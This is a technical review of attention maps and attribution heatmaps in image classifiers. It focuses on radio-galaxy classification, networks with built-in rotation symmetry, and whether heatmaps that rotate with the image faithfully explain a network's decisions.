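$$\sum_i w_i f_i = \sum_{j,k}\;\alpha_{jk}\sum_i w_i\,x_{ijk}$$

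The contribution of location (*j*, *k*) is $\alpha_{jk}\sum_i w_i x_{ijk}$. The contributions from all locations and all three gates add up exactly to the class score. Few image classifiers allow such a complete breakdown of the score, and Bowles's group could have plotted it with almost no extra work.

The attention map that they plotted instead shows only $\alpha_{jk}$. With two classes, the label depends on the difference between the two scores, so let $w_i$ now be the FRII weight minus the FRI weight. Suppose that there are two features with weights 2 and −1:

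| Location | Attention weight | Features | Weighted sum of features | Contribution to FRII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank sky beside a lobe | 1.0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hot spot | 0.5 | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.0 |
| Core | 0.3 | (1, 3) | −1 | −0.3 |

In this invented example, the blank sky is the brightest location on the map but contributes the least. The core counts against an FRII classification, but the map cannot show this because all its weights are positive.

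Blank sky also receives attention in the real maps. Bowles and colleagues show maps for one clear FRI and one clear FRII, and both are dark where the galaxy lies and brighter around it. At gate 3, all locations more than three pixels from any emission, and away from the image's edges, have the same features, because the 7 × 7 pixels that determine them are all zero. The combined contribution of these locations is a constant times their total attention weight, so moving attention among them would change the map but not that contribution. The two coarser gates are less affected, because their features cover enough of the image to include a nearby lobe even when centred on blank sky.

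The formula for the contributions divides up the score for the image as it is, but it does not predict the score after part of the image is removed. The weight $\alpha_{jk}$ depends on the gating signal, which covers more than half the width of the image, and in the main design also on the highest and lowest scores anywhere in the image. Removing a background source can therefore change the weight on the galaxy itself.

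For most of its figures, the group averaged the three gates' maps into one, which loses more information. The average weights the maps equally, though the classifier may rely heavily on one gate and hardly at all on another. The averaged map's brightness can also mislead. It peaks at 0.98 in the FRI example and 0.74 in the FRII example, but Bowles and colleagues explain that this difference only reflects how closely the peaks of the three separate maps coincide.

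### Choosing the maps that astronomers could read

Bowles and colleagues tried four ways of turning the gate's scores into attention weights: sigmoid, softmax, range normalisation and standardisation. Range normalisation rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Standardisation subtracts 0.5 from each score and divides by 0.25, which can produce negative weights. They also tried four ways of combining the gates, making sixteen networks.

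| Normalisation | Accuracy, main way of combining gates | Accuracy, average of all four ways | Where the average map is bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 84% | 82% | Central region |
| Sigmoid | 87% | 84% | Empty space around the sources |
| Softmax | 87% | 86% | Too sparse to be useful |
| Standardisation | 66% | 70% | Varies with the way of combining |

The group chose range normalisation. The sigmoid and softmax networks were slightly more accurate, but their maps for individual galaxies were hard to interpret. The difference of 3 percentage points amounts to about five of the 153 test galaxies, so range normalisation may not have reduced accuracy.

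A network with no attention gates was right 86% of the time, and networks with one, two and three gates were right 85%, 87% and 85% of the time. The task does not need attention, as was also true of the news texts that Wiegreffe and Pinter classified using uniform weights. Bowles and colleagues kept the third gate because the maps from one or two gates were more spread out and potentially harder for a person to interpret.

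They are open about this reasoning and recommend choosing a network whose maps match how astronomers classify by eye. When several networks are equally accurate, an astronomer may reasonably prefer the one that is easiest to inspect, and nobody has altered its maps to make them look better. But choosing this way weakens their other claim, that the maps align well with the regions an expert would examine. If researchers train sixteen networks and keep one because its maps look right, they should expect those maps to look right whether or not they explain the network's decisions.

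Range normalisation can also give a map strong contrast when the scores behind it barely differ. Scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 become weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, exactly as scores of 0, 5 and 10 do. A sigmoid would turn the first three scores into nearly identical weights of about 0.88. The added contrast is real in that the network multiplies its features by these weights, but every range-normalised map runs from 0 to 1, even when the scores are almost the same at every location.

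The contribution formula holds for all four normalisations, so it offers a fairer comparison than the attention maps do, but Bowles and colleagues did not plot the contributions. The sigmoid network's contributions might be concentrated on the lobes even though its attention weights are highest on empty sky. If so, the four networks would be using similar evidence, and the group would have chosen between ways of displaying that evidence. If the contributions differed as much as the maps, the networks would be classifying in different ways.

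### Average maps and misclassified galaxies

To check that the pattern was not limited to a few examples, the group averaged the maps over 100 randomly transformed copies of the test set. The average was a round spot in the centre for FRI galaxies and more like a ring for FRII galaxies, mainly because of gate 2. Early in training the two averages had been nearly the same. Bowles and colleagues point out that astronomers also look at the centre to recognise an FRI and at the lobes for an FRII.

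The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the two classes are defined by where the emission is brightest. Simply blurring each image, without any classifier, would also give a central spot for FRI galaxies and more light further out for FRII galaxies. The group's average of the input images has a centre dominated by FRI galaxies and rings further out. A blurred image would therefore have been a useful baseline, like the central spot that Ayyar's group used for photographs.

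The maps of misclassified galaxies provide a better clue. Bowles and colleagues averaged the maps separately for each combination of true and predicted class. The maps for wrong predictions were less distinct, and the size of their central region tended to match the predicted class. This links the maps to the network's output and not just to the catalogue's labels, but it is weak evidence about the cause, since an FRI that the network mistakes for an FRII may simply look like one.

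The group then classified each test galaxy in 1,000 random orientations, positions and sizes. Eight galaxies were wrong more than 95% of the time. Seven were FRI galaxies that the network called FRII, and only two of those had confident labels. Three of the eight are informative about what the maps can do:

- In source A, a confident FRI, the map is bright around a compact source near the centre. The researchers could not tell whether this was the core of the galaxy, so they could not tell whether the network or the label was wrong.
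- In source C, an uncertain FRI, the map is brighter near one lobe. They suggest that the network may have treated that lobe as a complete FRII galaxy.
- Source H, an uncertain FRII, has an unusually bright centre and no clear hot spots. The network may have called it an FRI for that reason, or because of a background source at the lower right, where the map is also bright.

These hypotheses are reasonable, and the maps helped to suggest them, but the maps cannot show which of the two explanations for source H is correct. Summing the contributions of the background source's pixels would show whether they counted towards FRI. Setting those pixels to zero and rerunning the network would show whether the label depended on them. This would be an unusually clean deletion test, because empty sky already has the value zero in these images, as the background did in the silicon wafer images.

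### Adding rotations and reflections

A year later, Bowles, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *E(2) Equivariant Self-Attention for Radio Astronomy*, replaced the ordinary convolutions with equivariant ones so that the attention maps would rotate with the image. Their "self-attention" is the same attention gate as before, not the transformer operation. They kept range normalisation and the linear classifier, and enlarged the filters from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 pixels to accommodate the rotations. They put few parameters after the gates, arguing that an attention map would represent the classification badly if large non-linear layers followed it.

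The group trained six equivariant networks, with 4, 8 or 16 rotations and with or without reflections. For comparison, it also trained LeNet, a small convolutional network without attention gates, and an ordinary network with them. It trained all eight on randomly rotated, reflected and slightly rescaled images.

| Network | Accuracy | AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, no attention | 82.9% | 0.905 | 4 hours |
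| Ordinary attention gates | 83.8% | 0.909 | 14 hours |
| C4 | 83.0% | 0.921 | 19 hours |
| C8 | 82.6% | 0.871 | 20 hours |
| C16 | 82.8% | 0.880 | 33 hours |
| D4 | 84.1% | 0.889 | 16 hours |
| D8 | 84.8% | 0.911 | 37 hours |
| D16 | 81.8% | 0.923 | 110 hours |

In the table, the six equivariant networks have an average accuracy of 83.2% and an average AUC of 0.899, both slightly below the ordinary attention network's. These figures do not support Bowles and colleagues' statement that the equivariant networks collectively did marginally better than the others.

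None of these differences is large enough to mean much. The test set contains 153 galaxies, so an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{153}} \approx 0.030$$

or about 3 percentage points. The whole range of the equivariant networks, from 81.8% to 84.8%, is 3 points wide, which corresponds to fewer than five galaxies. Testing each galaxy at many angles doesn't reduce this error much, because the copies all show the same 153 galaxies.

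Since every network classified the same galaxies, a comparison between two of them can be more precise. If there were 15 galaxies that only one of two equally accurate networks classified correctly, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be √15 / 153, or 2.5 percentage points. The group does not report the number of such galaxies, but it acknowledges that the small test set and noisy labels prevent it from separating the equivariant networks from the ordinary ones.

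An earlier study, *Fanaroff-Riley classification of radio galaxies using group-equivariant convolutional neural networks* (Scaife and Porter, 2021), gives a better estimate of the gain in accuracy. The networks had no attention gates, and Scaife and Porter trained each one five times. On the same 153 galaxies, an ordinary network averaged 82.6% accuracy and a D16 network 85.3%, with standard deviations of about 1.4 points between runs. The difference of 2.7 points is about three times the standard error due to random variation in training. Part of the difference could still be due to the particular galaxies in the test set.

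D16 was the best design in Scaife and Porter's study, but with attention gates it had the lowest accuracy, though its AUC was the highest of all eight. Bowles's group suggests that requiring symmetry under sixteen rotations and their reflections constrains 5 × 5 filters too severely and smooths away useful detail. But Scaife and Porter also used 5 × 5 filters, so filter size cannot be the whole explanation. The network with gates is much deeper, which may make the constraint more damaging, or the low accuracy may be due to chance.

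The equivariant networks learned in fewer passes through the data, and their training error fell further. Bowles and colleagues suggest this is because the networks do not have to learn each pattern separately at every angle. But each pass takes longer, and D16 took almost eight times as long to train as the ordinary attention network. These times are for full training runs, which continued after each network had reached its best version, so stopping early would have shortened them.

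### Smoother maps with a pattern of their own

Bowles and colleagues judged by eye that the equivariant maps are smoother and easier to interpret than the ordinary ones, and that they pick out the brightest points of the lobes and jets more clearly. Neither of the group's papers reports a deletion test or any measurement of where astronomers look when they classify a galaxy. The 2021 paper nevertheless states in its summary that equivariant networks statistically attend to the same features as human astronomers, though its conclusion says only that the maps seem to align better with what an expert would examine.

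The maps also contain a faint artifact, a pattern whose symmetry matches the number of rotations built into the filters. The researchers suspect that it arises from rotating small filters on a square grid. An astronomer unaware of this might mistake the pattern for structure in the galaxy.

This network may not be exactly equivariant even to quarter turns, which normally map a pixel grid exactly onto itself. In the original version, one pooling step combines 75 rows in pairs and drops the last one, so it groups the pixels differently after a half turn, as REViT's striding does. If the equivariant version kept this step, its maps would turn only approximately with the image. Bowles and colleagues do not report how closely a turned map matches the map of the turned image, which Crabbé and van der Schaar's score would have measured.

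### The lopsided average

The group's main evidence that symmetry helps is a comparison of average maps. For each network, they averaged the maps over the transformed test images in each class, then subtracted one class's average from the other's. The difference was nearly symmetric for the D8 network but lopsided for the ordinary one. The group remarks that the lopsided result does not reflect how an expert would approach the problem.

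The symmetric average tells us nothing about what the D8 network learned, because its design guarantees it. Let *e*(*x*) be the attention map for image *x*, and average the maps over all the turned and reflected copies of the image in the group *G*. For an equivariant network,

$$M = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} e(gx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} g\,e(x)$$

Applying any member *h* of the group to this average replaces each *g* in the sum by *hg*. That only changes the order of the terms, so *hM* = *M*. An equivariant network with untrained filters would have an equally symmetric average, and so would one that put all its weight on background sources. With random angles and a finite number of images, the same reasoning gives approximate symmetry.

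The lopsided average is more informative. The galaxies appeared at random angles, so they could not have favoured one side of the picture, and the asymmetry must come from the network. The ordinary network saw rotated and reflected copies throughout training, so this is good evidence that data augmentation did not make its attention maps equivariant. However, the evidence comes from a single trained network, and the group calls the asymmetry statistically significant without describing a test or saying how large the asymmetry is.

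A network with a lopsided map can still give the same label at every angle, since differences in the features could compensate for differences in the weights. Scaife and Porter tested the predictions directly by running each network 50 times per image with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units, and measuring how far the resulting probabilities for FRI and FRII overlapped. An overlap of 0 means that the network consistently favours one class, and 1 means that it cannot separate them. For one example galaxy, the overlap averaged over nine orientations was 0.30 for an ordinary network and below 0.01 for D16. The ordinary network's predictions were confident at some angles and uncertain at others, although it too had trained on random rotations.

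Across 104 test galaxies with confident labels, D16 was noticeably more confident than the ordinary network on 28% and noticeably less confident on 8%. On the rest, the two hardly differed. Built-in symmetry made predictions steadier for a minority of galaxies. Augmentation can be enough for some tasks. *Identification of multi-component LOFAR sources with multi-modal deep learning* (2024) tested a model on rotated and flipped images and concluded that its output did not depend on orientation, except when part of a source fell outside the image.

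### Later studies of radio galaxy maps

Two studies from 2025 examined heatmaps of radio galaxy classifiers in more detail, using attribution methods instead of attention weights. Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark analysis of saliency-based explainable deep learning methods*, compared ten methods on Xception, a convolutional network, using 770 MiraBest images. They preferred Grad-CAM and two related methods because these highlighted the centre of FRI galaxies and the outer regions of FRII galaxies. The other maps looked noisy or covered whole columns of pixels. They judged the maps by eye and left quantitative tests for future work, so a method that revealed a real flaw in the network would have looked worse than one that did not.

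Hossain, Shahal and colleagues (2025), in *RGC*, collected 2,060 galaxies in four classes: straight FRI, straight FRII, and galaxies whose jets bend at a wide or a narrow angle. They compared their own network, which has equivariant convolutions and was pretrained on 20,000 unlabelled radio images, with five ordinary networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs. On a combined score in which 1 is perfect, their network reached 0.79, and the best of the others, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXT, reached 0.80.

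Hossain and colleagues then compared each network's Grad-CAM maps with a mask of the visible source, and measured how concentrated the maps were and how far their peaks lay from the middle of the source. The equivariant network's maps closely followed the lobes, jets and bends. A vision transformer's maps matched the masks about as well, but roughly a fifth of them were diffuse, and others were tight rings around the brightest pixel. They conclude that only the equivariant network's maps consistently traced the structure of the galaxies.

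They describe this as faithful attention, but they measure it against the image rather than the network's decision. The mask contains every pixel above a brightness threshold, so a program that applied the same threshold without using the classifier would get a perfect similarity score. The networks' similarity scores don't follow their accuracy either. The vision transformer was the least accurate of the six, while ConvNeXT was the most accurate and its maps were only moderately similar to the sources.

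The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of symmetry, because the equivariant network differed from the others in its training images and depth. Its maps came from a layer after only two convolutions, where features still follow fine details of the image. The transformer's maps start as a grid of 14 × 14 patches, too coarse to follow a thin jet. The right control would have been an ordinary network with the same layers, trained on the same radio images.

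Hossain and colleagues also followed the maps during training on the labelled galaxies. The equivariant network's maps traced the sources from the earliest saved version and stayed stable afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the behaviour comes from the network's design and its earlier training on unlabelled images. That explanation is plausible, but the early result also means that the maps looked right before the network had finished learning to tell the four classes apart.

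## Whether a map that turns with the image is a faithful one

If a network's output stays exactly the same when the image is rotated, hiding a given part of the image has the same effect at every angle, so a faithful map has to turn with the image. But a map that turns with the image is not necessarily faithful, because many such maps have nothing to do with the network. Building symmetry into a classifier, as astronomers did for radio galaxies, therefore cannot by itself make its attention map faithful.

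### Why a faithful map has to turn

Suppose that someone hides region *R* of an image *x* with a plain fill and records how far the class score *f* drops. Let $h_R(x)$ be the image with the region hidden, so that the drop is

$$\Delta_R(x) = f(x) - f(h_R(x))$$

Now turn the image by *g* and hide the same content, which has moved to *gR*. If the fill looks the same after the turn, as solid black does, the result is the same picture as hiding first and turning afterwards. An exactly invariant network gives that picture the same score at both angles, so

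$$\Delta_{gR}(gx) = f(gx) - f\big(g\,h_R(x)\big) = f(x) - f(h_R(x)) = \Delta_R(x)$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this for hiding one input value at a time, and they prove a matching result for Integrated Gradients and related methods. With four patches and invented numbers, the drops might be:

```
before the turn     after a clockwise quarter turn
0.40  0.10          0.05  0.40
0.05  0.02          0.02  0.10
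```

A map that is brightest at the top left both before and after the turn highlights the most important patch in the first image but a patch that hardly matters in the second. Such a map is wrong for at least one of the two images, whatever the network is.

The argument holds only if turning the image leaves the fill, which Crabbé and van der Schaar call the baseline, unchanged. Black meets this condition, as does the image's average colour, because turning an image does not change its average. Random noise does not, nor does a fill that is darker at the top than at the bottom. The turn must also only move pixels to new places, so the proof covers quarter turns but not 45-degree turns.

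The argument also allows harmless inconsistencies between equally important regions. If either of a cat's ears is enough for the classifier to assign the label, a map could highlight the left ear at one angle and the right ear at another without ranking an unimportant region above an important one.

### Maps that turn without explaining anything

A map of the image's brightness turns with the image for every classifier, since it does not depend on the classifier. A round spot in the centre of the frame also counts as turning with the image, because rotation leaves it unchanged. The attention map of an equivariant network with random, untrained filters turns with the image too.

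Measurements on a trained network show the same problem. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, measured how well several kinds of heatmap followed random rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 photographs. A score of 1 means that the map follows the image perfectly. On an ordinary convolutional network, the plain gradient scored 0.69 and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82, although Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomisation test by Adebayo's group. It probably scores well because it highlights edges, which turn with the image whatever the network has learned.

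The equivariance score of Crabbé and van der Schaar needs care for a different reason. It averages over all the turns in the group, including the turn by zero degrees, which always scores 1. If the four-patch map from the beginning, with weights of 0.59, 0.22, 0.03 and 0.08, stays fixed when the image turns, its similarities at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are 1, 0.41, 0.27 and 0.41, so it still scores 0.52. With weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.25, a fixed map would score above 0.99. Attention weights are never negative and are often spread out, so a high score for an attention map may only mean that the map is nearly uniform. Subtracting each map's average before comparing would remove most of this effect.

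For an exactly invariant network, a map that turns with the image gets the same deletion score at every angle, provided the fill used for deleted pixels is invariant too. If the map is unfaithful for the upright image, it is equally unfaithful for the turned copies, so testing it on them adds no information about its faithfulness.

### When the inconsistent map is the accurate one

Most classifiers are not exactly invariant. Suppose that a network gives these probabilities of "cat" (the numbers are invented):

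| Photograph | Nothing hidden | Ears hidden | Tail hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Upside down | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.45 |

This network relies on the cat's ears at one angle and on its tail at the other, so a faithful map should highlight different parts of the cat in the two photographs. A map that turned perfectly with the image would be wrong about one of them, even though the network looks invariant when only its outputs for the whole photographs are compared. Crabbé and van der Schaar agree that explanations of models that are not perfectly invariant should not be exactly equivariant, but they expect a high equivariance score when the model is close to invariant.

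How close the model has to come depends on the kind of map. Let $\delta(x) = f(gx) - f(x)$ be the change in score when the image turns. Then

$$\Delta_{gR}(gx) - \Delta_R(x) = \delta(x) - \delta(h_R(x))$$

If the change is never more than 0.01, even for partly hidden images, the effect of hiding a region can differ between the two angles by at most 0.02. This condition is difficult to meet for partly hidden images. Data augmentation usually trains the network on turned copies of whole images, so it gives little assurance about images with a piece missing, and the cat network does not meet the condition for those images.

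The difference between the gradient maps at the two angles has no such limit, because it equals the gradient of δ, which can be large even when δ is small. For example, 0.001 sin(1000*t*) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. A gradient map can therefore change completely between two angles while the predictions and the effects of hiding regions stay almost the same.

If the ordinary galaxy classifier uses different evidence at different angles, its lopsided average map may be more faithful than a symmetric one would be.

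### Gradient maps of nearly invariant networks

Crabbé and van der Schaar's heatmap experiments tested attribution methods, not attention maps. The methods were Integrated Gradients, Gradient Shap, DeepLift and three that hide or shuffle parts of the input. On exactly invariant networks, Gradient Shap and the shuffling method consistently failed to follow the transformation, because both use random baselines, which break the condition on the fill.

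Two of their networks, which classified the photograph collections CIFAR-100 and STL-10, had built-in rotation and reflection symmetry. Both followed a design by Weiler and Cesa that reduces the symmetry with depth. The early layers have $D_8$ symmetry (eight rotations and their reflections), the next layers have $D_4$, and the last have only a single reflection. This design encourages invariance to rotation but does not guarantee it. The researchers used 500 test images from each collection and transformed them only by the eight symmetries in $D_4$, to avoid the artifacts that 45-degree turns introduce.

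The attribution maps followed the transformations much less closely than the maps from exactly invariant networks did. During training, the predictions stayed almost invariant, but the gradients lost their equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar also found this kind of gap with augmentation. In networks for heartbeat recordings and pictures of clothing, they replaced a pooling step that guarantees invariance to shifts with one that does not, and trained the networks on randomly shifted copies. The predictions were nearly invariant, but the attribution maps no longer followed the shifts reliably. They conclude that consistency can be fragile when a model's invariance is relaxed even slightly, though not in every case.

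These scores can't show whether the inconsistent maps were wrong. The gradients may have varied because of small fluctuations in the networks' output scores, or because the networks used different evidence at different angles. Hiding the highlighted regions at each angle would help distinguish these two causes.

An attention gate that takes all its inputs from the fully symmetric early layers could have the opposite fault, producing a map that is more consistent across angles than the network is. The map turns exactly with the image, but the later layers may use the gated features differently at different angles. At some angles, the map would then misrepresent what mattered to the network.

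### Whether an invariant network needs symmetric layers

A network can be invariant without being equivariant inside. For example, a program could turn every image until its brightest quarter was at the top left and then run an ordinary classifier. The label and the attention map would then be the same after any quarter turn of the original image (ignoring ties), because the classifier would always receive the same picture. Anyone who drew that map over the original image without turning it back would mark the wrong places.

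Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that, under certain assumptions, if a network made of ordinary layers is invariant or equivariant overall, every layer must be equivariant too, apart from neurons that play no part in the calculation. The main assumption is that the network is *identifiable*, meaning that any other parameters that compute the same function differ from the original ones only in trivial ways, such as the order of the neurons in a layer.

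For an invariant network, the main idea of the proof takes four steps:

1. Turning the image has the same effect on the first layer as turning that layer's filters the opposite way.
2. The output does not change, so the network with turned filters computes the same function as the original network.
3. Because the network is identifiable, the turned filters must be the original filters in a different order (or with some signs reversed, for certain activation functions).
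4. Turning the image therefore only reorders the first layer's features, which makes that layer equivariant. The same reasoning applies to the layers after it.

According to the theorem, an identifiable network that became exactly invariant through training alone would have to contain the same sets of turned filters that group-equivariant networks have by design.

The theorem's assumptions exclude most of the networks people use. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for simple fully connected networks with certain activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and for single-head attention without the softmax. They have only partial results for ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero, and the question remains open for deep networks with softmax attention. The theorem also doesn't cover residual connections, which every standard vision transformer has, and it requires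 exact symmetry, which data augmentation does not provide.

Shahverdi and colleagues checked whether approximate symmetry has a similar effect. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and, in the second half of training, penalised differences between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. Although the training did not require symmetric layers, the first layer of the networks with hyperbolic tangents learned mirrored pairs of filters. A linear transformation could predict that layer's response to a mirrored input with a typical error of 3% in a network that reconstructed images and 8% in a classifier. For upside-down flips, which the training did not penalise, the errors were 15% and 48%.

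Another of their networks had an attention layer with eight heads. When they mirrored the input, most heads' maps were roughly mirrored too, but two heads swapped roles, so neither head's new map mirrored its original one. Testing a map that combines all the heads is therefore safer, because swapping two heads leaves the total unchanged.

Shahverdi and colleagues note that building symmetry into a model can save parameters, data and computation, but they take no position on whether this is better than having the model learn it.

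### Averaging the maps

A developer can also get a consistent map without changing the network, by making a map for each of several transformed copies of the image, undoing the transformations and averaging the maps. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses this in an attribution method for vision transformers. The method treats the attention weights and other input-dependent factors as constants, so that the whole network reduces to one large matrix for each image. It makes 50 copies of the image with slight noise, small shifts and rotations of up to 20 degrees, and mirrors half of them on average. For each copy, it computes the matrix's effect on the class score and undoes the transformations. It then averages the results and multiplies them by the pixel values. The averaging does not make the map consistent under quarter turns, because no copy is turned that far.

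DAVE is designed to remove grid-like patterns that come from cutting the image into patches. Wróbel and colleagues tested its maps by putting four photographs of different classes together in a grid and measuring how much of the map for one class fell on the photograph of that class. On three transformers trained with labels, DAVE scored between 60% and 66%, and the best competing method on each scored between 54% and 58%. They concede that the patterns they remove contribute to the model's overall behaviour, but they remove them because patterns that are the same for every image do little to explain a particular prediction.

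A short calculation shows what an averaged map describes. Let *F* be the average of the network's scores over all the turned copies in a group *G*. For turns that only move pixels,

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(gx), \qquad \nabla F(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} g^{-1}\,\nabla f(gx)$$

The right-hand side of the second formula is the average of the gradient maps after turning them back. The averaged map is therefore exactly the gradient map of a different classifier, one that runs the network on every copy and averages the scores. The same holds for maps that record the effect of hiding each region. In the cat example, hiding the ears lowers the score by 0.55 in the upright photograph and 0.02 in the turned one, while hiding the tail lowers it by 0.01 and 0.50. The averages are about 0.29 for the ears and 0.26 for the tail. For the upright photograph, the averaged map therefore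 shows the tail as nearly as important as the ears, though the network hardly uses the tail there.

Crabbé and van der Schaar, writing about explanations in general, regard an averaged explanation as a description of all the equivalent inputs together, not as a corrected version of the original explanation. They prefer methods that are consistent by design.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests averaging directly. It applies one form of layer-wise relevance propagation to a base-size vision transformer and compares the maps for 565 photographs with and without averaging over 50 transformed copies.

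| Measure | Single map | Averaged map |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map inside the object | 0.509 | 0.520 |
| Brightest pixel inside the object | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Share of the top-ranked pixels inside the object | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| Pixel flipping (lower is better) | 6.97 | 7.72 |
| Time per image | 0.10 s | 4.93 s |

Pixel flipping is a deletion test, limited here to the first 20% of steps. Averaging put more of the top-ranked pixels on the object, but the ranking became a poorer guide to which pixels the network's output depended on. The 95% confidence intervals for the two flipping scores do not overlap, and the averaged map's score is about two thirds of the way from the unaveraged map's score to the plain gradient's (8.08). The averaged map may score worse because it describes the averaged classifier, while the test uses the original one. Turning the maps back could also have blurred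 them, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

DAVE did better than its competitors in its own deletion test, but that test first hides the pixels that a map ranks as least important. A map can correctly identify pixels that have little effect on the network's output and still be wrong about which ones affect it most.

### Training the network to be consistent

Unlike averaging, which changes only the heatmap, a training penalty changes the network itself. Wang and Wang's network, SITE, generates a template for each class from the input image. It multiplies each template by the image's features, location by location, and sums the products to get the class score. The heatmap shows these products, enlarged to the size of the image. During training, SITE receives randomly rotated and shifted images, and a penalty applies if the templates, once turned back, do not resemble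 typical features of their classes.

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on untransformed CIFAR-10 photographs: SITE classified 89.2% correctly, compared with 86.2% for an ordinary network with the same feature layers and training images. Wang and Wang also hid the pixels that each upright image's map ranked lowest, transformed the result at random and ran the classifier. Accuracy fell more slowly with SITE's own maps than with six other kinds of heatmap of the same network, except when they hid less than about a fifth of the pixels. This is better evidence of faithfulness than maps that match, because it shows that regions the map marked as unimportant in the upright image were also fairly unimportant after the image was transformed.

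Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, warn that training two maps to match does not ensure that the network uses matching evidence. The ripples described above show one way the maps can match when the evidence does not. If a tiny change in the score can alter the gradients completely, training can make the gradient maps match while hardly changing what the network uses.

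Their alternative starts from the effect of showing and hiding regions. A search divides the image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time, choosing regions that support the predicted class when shown and weaken it when hidden. It stops when the visible regions alone give the class a probability of 0.7. The researchers then transform the image, for example by mirroring it, and penalise the network unless the corresponding regions come out on top in the same order. They compared the results with two earlier methods, GC and CGC, that match gradient-based maps. These are the figures for ViT-B/16, a base-size transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes:

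| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

Stability is the overlap between the highlighted regions before and after mirroring, with a deduction for large regions. It rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. GC and CGC did not improve stability, which fits the warning about matching maps.

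However, the comparison is biased towards the new method. Jiao and colleagues measured stability with the same kind of search that they used in training. Because of the deduction, smaller regions also raise the score, and the highlighted area shrank from 55% of the image to 31% on the full ImageNet collection. The insertion score has a similar problem, because the training rewards the network for recognising a class from a few regions. A higher score therefore partly reflects a change in the network rather than maps that describe it more accurately. With a gradient-based map that played no part in the training, the brightest point fell on the object slightly less often after training than before (86.4% of images, down from 86.6%).

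There is some evidence that the same training made the network itself more robust. It raised the average accuracy of two convolutional networks on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images by 0.55 and 0.33 points. These gains are small, but they do not depend on the choice of heatmap.

### Comparing networks with and without built-in symmetry

The routes to a consistent map differ in what they change:

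| Route | What changes | Does the map turn exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant layers | The network | Yes, for quarter turns and reflections, if every step respects them |
| Data augmentation | The network, through training | Not guaranteed |
| Penalty for inconsistency | The network, through training | Not guaranteed |
| Averaging the maps | Only the picture | Yes, if the average covers the whole group equally |
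| Averaging the maps and the scores | The picture and the classifier | Yes, under the same condition |

The last method removes the mismatch between an averaged map and the classifier it is supposed to explain when the map shows gradients or the effects of hiding regions. It requires running the network once for every rotation and reflection in the group.

None of the studies in this section ran deletion tests on the attention maps of two networks that differ only in whether symmetry is built in. Radio galaxies would suit this experiment because blank sky is a natural fill for the deleted regions. The experiment would need an attention-gate network with built-in $D_4$ symmetry and two ordinary ones, all trained on rotated and reflected copies of the images. One ordinary network should match the symmetric one in parameters and the other in computation, since no single network can match it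 in both. Each design should have several training runs. The first step should be to confirm that the symmetric network's output is the same in all eight orientations, for partly hidden images as well as whole ones.

Because deletion scores from different networks are hard to compare directly, a better measure is the margin by which the attention map beats a blurred copy of the image on the same network. The blurred copy also turns with the galaxy, so the margin excludes anything the attention map gains just by following the bright emission. A larger margin for the symmetric network means that built-in symmetry has made the map more faithful. If the margin is about the same, the symmetry has made the map more consistent but no better as an explanation.

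The researchers could also test the ordinary networks by ordering the deletions for each galaxy in two ways, first by the network's map for that orientation and then by its map for another orientation, turned to match. If the map for the galaxy's actual orientation does better, the differences between the network's maps reflect real changes in the evidence. If both maps do equally well, the differences are probably noise, and averaging the maps would lose little.

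The standard test set of 153 galaxies may be too small to detect subtle effects. If the difference in deletion score between two networks has a standard deviation of 0.17 across galaxies, similar to the spread between images in the study by Ayyar's group, the standard error is about 0.014. The experiment could then miss a true difference smaller than about 0.03.
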